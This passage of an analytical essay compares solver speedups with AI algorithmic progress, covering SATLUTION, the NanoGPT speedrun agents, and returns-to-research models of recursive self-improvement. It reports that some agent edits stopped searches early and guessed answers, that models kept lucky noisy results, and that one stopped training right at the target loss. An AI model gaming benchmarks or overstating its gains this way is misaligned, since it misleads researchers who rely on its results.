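None of the rows fully covers post-training, the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of text, when developers teach it to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as they would have with ten times more training compute. These models also cost much more to run, which isn't counted in training compute. Labs publish too little about their spending on post-training for anyone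 to fit a reliable trend. Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency gains across all of training is 10× a year, with an 80 percent range of 2× to 50×, though it says the guess might change from day to day.

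## AI agents that improve solvers and training code by small edits

If progress consists of small changes that can be scored on a benchmark, a program should be able to continue it by proposing such changes and keeping the ones that help. Researchers have tried this with AI agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and act on the results, often for days. The agents have worked on SAT solvers and on the code that trains small language models. On code that people had already refined, they have matched one or a few typical human improvements, mostly by combining and tuning known techniques.

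### Rewriting a SAT solver

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system developed largely at NVIDIA that rewrites complete SAT solvers. SATLUTION started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, four of them versions of Kissat. In each cycle, one Claude model wrote a plan and another edited the code. The new version first had to compile and run on 115 simple formulas without crashing or giving a wrong answer. Separate software then checked every solution the solver reported on a larger set of problems, and every proof that a formula had none.

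Each version that passed these checks ran on the 400 problems from the 2024 competition. Each run used 800 computers in parallel and took little longer than the time limit for a single problem. The results went back to the planning model, and any version that beat the current best became the new best.

After 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues tested the solvers on the 2025 competition problems, which the agents had not used. The three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344 problems. On the same machines, the 2025 winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331, slightly more than in the official results. The whole process cost about $1,900 in model use and an estimated $9,000 to $13,500 in computing time.

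The 13-problem lead is about 4 percent, similar to the progress in a good recent year in the museum's results. Luck may have inflated the lead a little if Yu and colleagues picked the three best versions by their 2025 results. They also ran the comparison themselves. Testing on older collections would be a useful check, as it was for the 2023 competition winner.

The score improved fastest in the first five to ten cycles, when the agents made obvious changes such as combining the strengths of the five starting solvers. Many later changes used bandits, simple learning rules that try several settings during a run and shift towards whichever works best. Kissat-MAB, an earlier solver, used a bandit to choose between two branching rules. The agents extended the use of bandits to restarts, the deletion of learned clauses and the effort spent shortening those clauses. They also adopted a symmetry-breaking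 tool from one of the starting solvers and made the data structure for watched literals more compact.

How much each edit contributed is unknown. Yu and colleagues consider ablations difficult because the edits added more than 10,000 lines of code and depend heavily on one another. One or two edits could account for most of the lead on the 2025 problems, although the steady improvement over 70 cycles suggests that many small gains accumulated.

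The agents also needed more help than the word "autonomous" in the paper's title suggests. People wrote the software that checked and timed the solvers, stepped in when the agents could not fix crashes or wrong answers, and chose the broad strategies in the later cycles because the agents lacked good ideas specific to SAT. In an early trial without a set of human-written rules, 7 of 20 cycles failed and 8 made the solver much worse. Some edits in such trials stopped the search early and guessed that a formula had a solution. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well agents carry out ideas than of whether they can invent them.

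### The records of the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public machine-learning contest with a step-by-step record of progress. Contributors try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The first entry, in May 2024, trained a model with 124 million parameters in 45 minutes. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported in a post on X that an AI system from a group called Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

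Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a February 2025 copy of the project's page, lists the first 21 records. The table uses their times to break down the gain made by June 2026.

| Record | Main changes | Time | Speedup | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45 → 31.4 min | 1.43× | 10% |
| 3 | Muon optimiser | 31.4 → 24.9 min | 1.26× | 6% |
| 5 | Four changes to the network and its starting values | 22.3 → 15.2 min | 1.47× | 11% |
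| 9 | New connections between layers, two smaller changes | 10.8 → 8.2 min | 1.32× | 8% |
| 12 | FlexAttention, with a much longer context | 7.2 → 5.03 min | 1.43× | 10% |
| Other 15 steps up to record 21 | | | 3.07× | 31% |
| All steps after record 21 | | 3.00 min → 77.34 s | 2.33× | 24% |

Multiplying the speedups from each step gives about 36×, slightly more than the direct ratio of 35×, because a change in the timing rules added about four seconds to record 21. On a log scale, the three largest steps account for 31 percent of the total speedup and the five largest for 45 percent.

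Even the largest steps mostly combined several changes or borrowed existing ideas. Record 5 combined four changes, and record 12 came largely from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released component of PyTorch, the speedrun's software library. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, classified the first 77 records by the origin and depth of their ideas. Techniques imported directly from papers or libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted techniques 3.0-fold, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6-fold. On a log scale, the invented ideas account for about 14 percent of the total speedup. Like the 1998 CPLEX release, the early records drew on a backlog of published ideas.

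Progress became more even once the backlog ran low. METR (2026) later found that no contribution after record 19 exceeded 8 percent. Training time still fell by 57 percent by record 82, an average speedup of about 1.3 percent per record. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* roughly estimates the time saved by each of 16 changes made during part of this period. The savings range from half a second to four seconds and add up to 28 seconds, so the largest accounts for about 14 percent.

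METR estimates that each 1 percent of speedup cost about $200 of human labour before record 19 and about $2,500 afterwards, when the gains were smaller. The estimate is based on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's guesses about the rest. It leaves out the work behind ideas that contributors took from published research, so it understates the cost of the early progress. By the same rough method, an invented change took about eight times as much effort per 1 percent as an imported one. After record 19, the cost per 1 percent stayed surprisingly stable while the training time halved.

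### Agents repeating the human records

The speedrun's history can also serve as an exam. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the early records into 19 tasks. In each, an agent receives the code of one record and tries to match the next. Its score is the fraction of the human speedup that it recovers:

(old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − next record's time).

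For example, record 11 took 7.2 minutes and record 12 took 5.03. An agent that cuts the time from 7.2 to 7.0 minutes recovers 9 percent of that improvement.

Without hints, none of the agents recovered more than 20 percent on average. With hints, the best result was 46 percent, by OpenAI's o3-mini, which had received pseudocode, a text description and a short paper about the change. The agents therefore had difficulty implementing a change even when it was described to them. On the FlexAttention step, o3-mini recovered 10 percent on average, and adding an explanation of FlexAttention with examples reduced that to 6 percent.

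Errors also accumulated when the agent had to build on its own earlier code instead of the human record. It recovered about 60 percent of the gain from the first step, 20 percent from the second and none from the third. Progress through many small gains requires each one to build on the last, which these agents could not do reliably. They used models from early 2025, and later models have done better.

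### Agents trying to set new records

By April 2026, the official history credited four records to AI agents working with a human partner. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate in depth, though they didn't look very different from recent human records. One of the agents found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months without anyone noticing. The number of failed attempts and the amount of human direction behind these records are unknown.

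METR's later study avoids this problem by reporting every run. It started six models from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days on model use and experiments. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The models had kept lucky results, as a human team can when it tests many small changes on noisy benchmarks. The two newest models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made real gains of about 1.5 percent and 1 percent, respectively, equivalent to one or two human records.

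METR also calculated the budget up to which an agent achieves more than human labour for the same money. If 1 percent takes $2,500 of labour, that budget is $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of labour. At $1,000 per 1 percent, both budgets fall below $200, and at $10,000 they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. The agents also used their GPUs inefficiently, although METR doubts that a more efficient setup would have raised the total speedup much.

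The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' main changes and judged about 70 percent of them good enough to accept. He thought the best idea was GPT-5.5's rewrite of how the program loads text, which it made after studying its own training logs. He would have rejected others, such as stopping training as soon as the loss reached 3.28, because they were too closely fitted to the target. He described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs" and thought it less useful for other models than typical human contributions.

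A larger experiment used a separate track of the speedrun, where contributors may change only the optimiser and related settings and try to reach the target in the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents did about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. The better agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the human record of 2,990.

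The agents needed people to keep supplying ideas. They read the human contributors' latest submissions, and the winning recipe relied on an optimiser variant, Contra-Muon, that one of those contributors had published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new in a separate phase, the agents failed to improve on the baseline. The company's staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

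The agents kept adding components and rarely tested whether they could remove any. When Prime Intellect had them switch off one component at a time, they found that some made the recipe worse. Removing those and retuning some settings saved about 20 steps, a third of the final lead over the human record. A history of accepted improvements therefore doesn't reliably show which components make the final recipe fast.

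### A 52-fold gain on Anthropic's own task

Anthropic reports much larger gains in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). On an internal test in which its Claude models try to speed up training code, the company measured a speedup of about 3× in May 2025 and about 52× in April 2026.

A speedup this large probably depends as much on the starting code as on the models. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun needed two years and about 80 records for a 35-fold gain, and when agents took over near the end of that history, they added only 1 or 2 percent. Code that can still become 52 times faster must be poorly optimized, more like the speedrun's first entry than its 78th. The rise from 3× to 52× shows that the models became much better at one fixed task within eleven months. It doesn't mean that they speed up AI research 52-fold, since researchers spend little of their time on code that can be improved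 that much.

### Ideas that a benchmark score can miss

In all of these tests, people had also decided what counts as success, and their choice affected what the agents improved. While SATLUTION's feedback emphasised the number of problems solved, its solvers improved mostly on unsatisfiable formulas. After Yu and colleagues added the PAR-2 score, which also rewards speed, the agents shifted their effort to satisfiable ones. Much of AI research has no score this clear and cheap to obtain, since testing a method for training the largest models can cost millions of dollars.

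An agent that keeps only edits that raise the score can also reject the first step toward a large improvement. If it had judged Grasp by the museum's anniversary problems, for example, it would have discarded clause learning five years before Chaff showed the technique's value.

Tests on small models have a similar weakness, because they undervalue innovations that help more at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. The speedrun's score also poorly predicts which ideas will spread. Introducing Muon accounts for only 6 percent of the speedrun's log gain, but developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have since adopted it.

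None of these experiments shows whether an agent could have invented clause learning or the transformer. Giving a current model a SAT solver from 1995 wouldn't settle the question, because the model's training data describes the later advances. METR had this problem on a smaller scale when it started agents from record 12 of the speedrun and found that the models' training data had contaminated the results.

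## How far solver progress can inform views of AI progress

Science advisers cited solver speedups as evidence about algorithms in general before forecasters applied them to AI. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Thompson, 2021) recounts that in 2010 the US president's council of science advisers relied on data about linear solvers to claim that, in many areas, better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. By Bixby's figures, software sped up linear programming 3,300-fold up to 2004, and hardware sped it up 1,600-fold. The gain from software was only about twice the gain from hardware, and data from one field is weak evidence for a claim about many.

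AI forecasters have used the same records to study whether progress comes in a few large jumps and how much progress additional research produces. If AI systems could do AI research, they would add a lot of research effort, so forecasts of how fast they could improve their successors depend heavily on how much progress that effort would produce.

### Lumpy or smooth progress

Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2008 over whether AI progress would be "lumpy", and debated the subject again in 2011. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a later essay, quotes Yudkowsky's argument that an AI rewriting its own methods would either run out of useful improvements quickly or "go FOOM", racing far ahead. Steady growth, he argues, would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

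Hanson expects no such jump. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that most innovation consists of many little things, with occasionally a few bigger ones, and that citations to academic papers aren't lumpy in any field. But citations measure attention, and solver speedups are closer to what the two disagree about.

Katja Grace collected such data for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's post about her work, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, says the data were meant to shed light on the returns to investment in intelligence. MIRI also published Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on that question, which the announcement *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* calls a more coherent successor to the debate.

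*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) surveyed SAT solving, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. For industrial and handcrafted SAT problems, Grace compared the fastest times in 189 cases where a problem appeared in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. The fastest time fell by an average of 35 percent over two years, or 19 percent per year. Her summary gives a lower range, 5 to 15 percent a year, than her tables, where the yearly averages run from 12 to 29 percent depending on the type of problem.

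Grace's way of averaging makes the speedup look smaller than a geometric mean would. She took the ordinary average of new time divided by old time, and found that these ratios were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, apart from a few problems that took longer than before. With a perfectly even spread, the ordinary average would be 0.5, a speedup of 2, while the geometric mean would be 0.37, a speedup of 2.7.

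For integer programming, Grace reports that speed roughly doubled every year. She took this figure from Bixby's slides, so it comes from multiplying the speedups between consecutive CPLEX versions. Comparing the first and last versions directly gives only 30 percent a year. She warns that integer programming attracted attention because it had improved so much, and that competitions planned in advance are better evidence than examples chosen afterwards.

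Grace's best-known conclusion is that algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much progress as hardware. Neither kind of solver fits that range well. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, reducing solving time by 10 percent a year is about 30 percent as much progress on a log scale, and doubling solver speed every year is 200 percent as much. The range is closer to her findings for chess, Go and physics simulations. AI Impacts cautions that the findings don't cover developments since 2013, especially in machine learning.

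Grace concludes that improvements tend to be incremental and look fairly smooth over several years, which supports Hanson. But her SAT competition data start in 2007, six years after Chaff, the solver behind the museum's largest jump. She also quotes running times from João Marques-Silva that go back to 1994, and progress looks less smooth there. The largest speedups in his data tend to come early, when solvers went straight from timing out on a problem to solving it in a modest time, although he chose the problems to illustrate fast progress. Grace notes that some CPLEX versions brought more than five times as much progress as others, and that almost all the progress in chess programs since 2006 seemed to have come in one jump.

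The size of a jump matters less to the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky than whether one team can keep the benefit to itself. Solver history gives Hanson some support. CPLEX 6.5 became about ten times faster largely by using published ideas, so competitors could have done the same, and Gurobi and COPT later caught up with established solvers within a few years. However, Yudkowsky's argument depends on a feedback loop in which a better system writes the next one. Solvers never had that loop, so their history can't refute his argument.

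### What additional research effort produces

Even without a feedback loop, past data can show how much progress came with growing research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced for productivity in whole economies:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

Here A is the efficiency of the software, I is research effort, and θ is a constant. A larger β means further improvements become harder to find as the software gets better. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at once, and it is below 1 if they often duplicate one another's work.

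The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. When effort grows steadily for a long time, efficiency grows r times as fast as effort. Each doubling of effort then comes with a doubling of efficiency if r is 1, an eightfold gain if r is 3, and a gain of about 40 percent if r is ½.

The value r = 1 becomes a threshold if the software does the research. Suppose that making AI software twice as efficient lets the same computers do twice as much research, and that nothing else limits progress. Then I grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, later doublings take:

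| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | Each doubling comes faster |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | Steady exponential growth |
| ½ | 24 months | 48 months | Each doubling comes more slowly |

With r = 2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 41 months. No real program could reach that, so the formula must stop applying at some point. But progress could still speed up for a while if r is above 1, as Yudkowsky expected, and it would slow down if r is below 1. His "exactly right" rate of diminishing returns is r = 1.

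Erdil and colleagues estimated r for four kinds of software where they had only one figure for long-run progress. They began with a wide range of possible values, from 0.03 to 37, and calculated how much that one figure narrowed it. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications.

| Software | Efficiency doubles every | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range |
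|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |

SAT is the only one whose whole range lies above 1, but nobody measured its two-year doubling time. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from a claim in the abstract of Fichte and colleagues' Time Leap Challenge paper that algorithms have had at least as much impact on SAT solving as hardware. They combined this claim with Moore's law, which they took to mean that hardware efficiency doubles every two years. The Time Leap Challenge paper counted solved problems and did not estimate a speedup.

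Moore's law probably overstates how much faster hardware made these programs. Doubling every two years gives a factor of about 1,000 over two decades, but Koch and colleagues found that computers ran the same solver only about 20 times faster. If SAT algorithms had also contributed a factor of 20, their efficiency would have doubled every 4.6 years. Erdil and colleagues also report a rougher method, which divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort. It gives an r of 4.2 with a doubling time of two years and about 1.8 with 4.6 years. The abstract says "at least", though, so the true r could be higher.

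The large difference between SAT and linear programming also comes almost entirely from the assumed doubling times. The published figures imply that the number of authors grew at nearly the same rate, about 8 percent a year for SAT and 7 percent for linear programming.

Erdil and colleagues give no estimate of r for integer programming, and one made with the same rough method would depend on how the speedup is measured. If effort there also grew by 7 percent a year, multiplying the speedups from CPLEX 1.2 to 11.0 would give an r of nearly 9, while comparing those two versions directly would give less than 4.

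Author counts are also a doubtful measure of effort. Many people who write about linear programming presumably use solvers rather than improve them, while a company's developers may publish nothing. The count also leaves out the computers that developers use for testing. Testing has become much cheaper, and the formula attributes any resulting benefit to the researchers.

The chess program Stockfish has much better data. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers, so Erdil and colleagues could measure effort by the number of tests per day. They also had 255 measurements of playing strength. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but a fit to the whole series gives about 0.8, with a standard error of 0.15. Stockfish also improved sharply in 2020, when its developers added a small neural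 network to judge positions.

A single figure per field is not enough to check whether the formula describes SAT or linear programming. Erdil and colleagues had 66 yearly observations for the US economy and still could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

### How much a borrowed estimate can change

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply this approach to AI research. They cite Erdil and colleagues, along with a 2025 report by Eth and Davidson, as evidence that software progress doesn't accelerate by itself. It would need an additional loop in which better AI contributes to research. In their model, progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or computing power if

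r × (effect of capabilities on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capabilities) > 1.

For AI, they take r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and estimate the last term at 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make research about 15 percent more productive.

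Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase in productivity is at most about 9 percent per index point. They get this figure by spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported from Claude over a rise of 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the effect per point to be growing.

Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion would change if r for AI were as high as the central estimate for SAT, because the threshold would fall to about 4 percent, below their estimate of 9 percent. The threshold would be 14 percent with the value for linear programming and 19 percent with the value for Stockfish. They don't use any of these values for AI, but the differences show how much could depend on the choice of comparison.

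They obtained r = 1 by dividing growth rates, the method that gave a value nearly three times too high for Stockfish. This method works if efficiency has been growing at a steady rate. They consider that a reasonable approximation for AI's past, but not for a future in which AI does much of the research.

### Fixed problems and open-ended abilities

A solver works on a fixed task and can, at least in principle, prove that its answer is correct. Once one solver has proved that the best plan is worth 40, a better solver can only reach the same answer sooner. A better language model may write a program that earlier models could not have written even with unlimited time, and there may be no proof that the program is correct.

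Solver progress and AI progress are easier to compare when AI researchers also use a fixed target. Training a model to a given loss is as well defined as solving a given integer program. In both fields, the size of the total gain depends on an estimate of what the old method would have needed, because CPLEX 1.2 timed out on most of Bixby's models and nobody has trained an LSTM large enough to match a modern language model.

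The comparison is weaker for abilities that no single score captures. Grace expects easily measured qualities to improve faster than vaguer ones, particularly when developers use the measurements to guide their work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. In their model, narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones improve much more slowly. Solver records are evidence about the narrow kind, because developers can tell within hours whether a change worked.

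### Testing and removing one change

Solver developers can run a proposed change on thousands of problems overnight, but an AI lab can't train thousands of frontier models to test one. Solver developers can therefore tell many real gains of 1 or 2 percent from luck, which makes such gains much easier for them to accumulate.

AI labs narrow the gap by testing on smaller models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. The NanoGPT speedrun shows that small gains can accumulate in machine learning too when a run takes minutes. But these tests help only if the results carry over to large models.

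Ablation also takes less compute in a solver, because developers don't have to train a new model for each component they leave out. But when researchers retrain a network, its parameters adjust to the missing component, whereas the rest of a solver stays as its developers tuned it. A retrained model may therefore be closer than an ablated solver to the best version that could be built without the component, although other choices, such as the learning rate, don't adjust unless someone tunes them again.

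### Unused ideas

The 1998 jump in integer programming came mostly from theory that developers of commercial solvers had ignored for decades. Machine learning has had at least one similar episode. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton's team won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, compared with about 25 percent for others. In an email that Grace quotes, Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, described the method as his "good old convolutional net" with a few tricks. He credited the success to a very efficient implementation on graphics processors, which let the team train a model in about a week and spend eight months trying improvements.

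In both cases, engineers got a sudden gain from old ideas, but the obstacles differed. CPLEX's developers needed a reliable LP solver and a decision to do the work, while Hinton's team also needed hardware that had only recently become available. Some unused ideas in AI may likewise need more computing power, rather than just someone to implement them.

A backlog of unused ideas also distorts estimates of the returns to research. If researchers develop ideas from 1957 to 1990 and a company adopts them in 1998, the formula relates the gain mainly to effort around 1998. The resulting r is too high for predicting what new effort will achieve once the backlog is gone. AI labs have large staffs who read new papers quickly, so they may have less of a backlog than CPLEX did. If so, a value of r from CPLEX's gains around 1998 would be a poor guide to the labs' r.

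### Tuned benchmarks and training data

Solver developers and AI labs both tune their systems to public tests. SAT researchers can check for this by running old and new solvers on problems that neither group of developers had seen. Grace did something similar with randomly generated problems, which are new in every competition. She concluded that tuning did not have a big effect because progress was faster on these than on reused problems. In her tables, solving time fell by 29 percent a year on the harder random problems, 12 percent on the easier ones, and 19 percent on reused problems, which supports her conclusion only for the harder random problems.

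The same check is harder for language models. Developers may have chosen settings that suit a solver's test problems, but the solver normally doesn't contain the answers. A language model's training data may include both the test questions and their answers. Researchers can write new questions, but they can't easily find out how much of an old improvement came from memorization.

Solvers have no close equivalent to training data. The nearest thing is the library of problems on which developers test their changes, because it influences which rules they add. But customers receive only the program, so the whole speedup on a given machine comes from the software. In AI, better data may account for much of the gain that researchers attribute to algorithms. A solver technique's share of the speedup is therefore comparable with an AI technique's share of the gain from better training recipes, but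 not with its share of all AI progress.

Data could also limit AI progress, though it never limited solver progress. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering the text used for early training gives a one-time boost. They are more optimistic about data for later training, which labs can buy or produce, and AI systems might help create.

### Gains that grow with scale

The closest similarity is that the largest gains in both fields appear at large scale. Newer LP software gained far more on problems with over 500,000 constraints than on the average problem, and the advantage of clause learning can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. In AI, Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute. Tests on small problems or small models would understate these gains.

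The same arithmetic applies to both. Suppose an old solver's time grows with the cube of a problem's size, n³, and a new one's with the square, n². With a time budget T, the new solver can handle size T^(1/2). The old solver would need T^(3/2) to solve the same problem, so the gain is

T^(3/2) / T = T^(1/2).

On a computer ten times faster, the new solver's advantage becomes about three times larger, even though neither program has changed. In the earlier formula for AI training, the gain grows as C^(b/a − 1), where a and b describe how quickly the old and new methods improve with compute C. Setting a = ⅓ and b = ½, the rates at which the two solvers' problem sizes grow with running time, gives the same exponent of ½.

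For forecasts of AI research, the question is what happens if computing power stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple models of capabilities C, with algorithms A and training compute T. The usual one is C = A × T, in which better algorithms always help. In an extreme alternative,

C = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capabilities from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. If the second model were right, AI systems that did all the research could make little progress without more computers. Cunningham and colleagues think that Gundlach and colleagues have conclusively ruled out the first model, which is a strong verdict on experiments with very small models.

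They also suggest a different reason for the pattern, which is that AI researchers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because computing power was growing. Someone with small computers has little reason to look for a method that helps only on much larger ones, and couldn't test it. If computing power stopped growing, researchers (or AI systems) might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Past dependence on scale would then be weak evidence of how fast AI could improve on a fixed set of computers.

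Solver developers have similar incentives. Customers have little reason to buy a new solver that only cuts a run from a tenth of a second to a hundredth, and the SAT Competition asks for problems that take an old solver more than a minute. There is some evidence that these incentives affect the software. In the tests by Fichte and colleagues, the 2019 version of Lingeling performed worse on the 1999 computer than the 2013 version did, presumably because its developers had stopped caring about such slow machines.

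But incentives can't fully explain why solvers improved more on harder problems. Part of the pattern comes from measurement, since easy problems leave little time to save and some problems are classed as slow because of an unlucky run. In Grace's SAT data, problems that first took more than 100 seconds improved by 24 percent a year, while those that took under a second improved by 9 percent. She grouped the problems by their earlier times, though, so these measurement effects could account for part of the gap.

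Another part is mathematical, since theorists have proved that clause learning's advantage grows exponentially on some families of formulas. It would grow this way even if every developer cared only about small problems, because developers' priorities influence which methods they look for and how they tune them, but not how the time a given method needs grows with problem size.

Evidence from AI also suggests that researchers can make fast progress at small scale when they aim for it. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun reduced the training time for one small model 35-fold in two years. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They put Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale rate at only 1.5-fold a year. The comparison isn't exact, because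 using the same chips more efficiently can also shorten training time without reducing the number of operations.

A contest on small problems with a one-second time limit could test this idea directly for solvers. If progress on those problems became as fast as on hard ones, developers' priorities would explain much of the difference. If progress stayed slow, the cause would more likely be the mathematics.

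### The size of a gain and the size of a research task

Solver records show how much faster programs became but contain very little information about how much work each improvement took. A tenfold speedup can come from 116 successive gains of 2 percent. If each gain takes one person a week, all of them would take that person more than two years. A team could finish much sooner if its members can work on different gains at the same time. The exponent λ is meant to capture this effect of parallel work.

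A little work can also produce a very large speedup. Some of Bixby's tricks came from studying a single model closely, and they made that model a million times faster to solve. Clause learning, however, needed five years of further work by others before it clearly improved on older solvers.

Detecting a small gain can take a large experiment. Suppose the results of identical training runs typically vary by 5 percent. Detecting a 10 percent gain with reasonable confidence then takes two runs of each version, but detecting a 2 percent gain takes fifty of each. At $1 million per run, the first test costs $4 million and the second $100 million. A solver developer can detect small gains simply by adding more test problems.

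Even if AI progress consists of many small gains, AI agents may not be able to produce them through many small tasks. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs. They note that agents in METR's speedrun experiments found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. They compare this to picking apples, where the ones within easy reach soon run out.

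Progress on the easy parts may also stop mattering. Cunningham and colleagues consider a program with two necessary steps whose times add up. If each takes 50 hours and AI makes one a hundred times faster, the total falls only from 100 hours to 50.5. Even if that step took no time at all, the program would be only twice as fast as before.

Integer-programming solvers have mostly avoided this limit because their solving time is roughly the number of nodes times the time per node. Exploring a hundredth as many nodes therefore makes a solver about a hundred times faster, even if its LP software hasn't improved. This helped integer-programming solvers keep getting faster after LP algorithms stalled around 2004. But once a solver needs only one node, only faster LP software or presolve can speed it up further.
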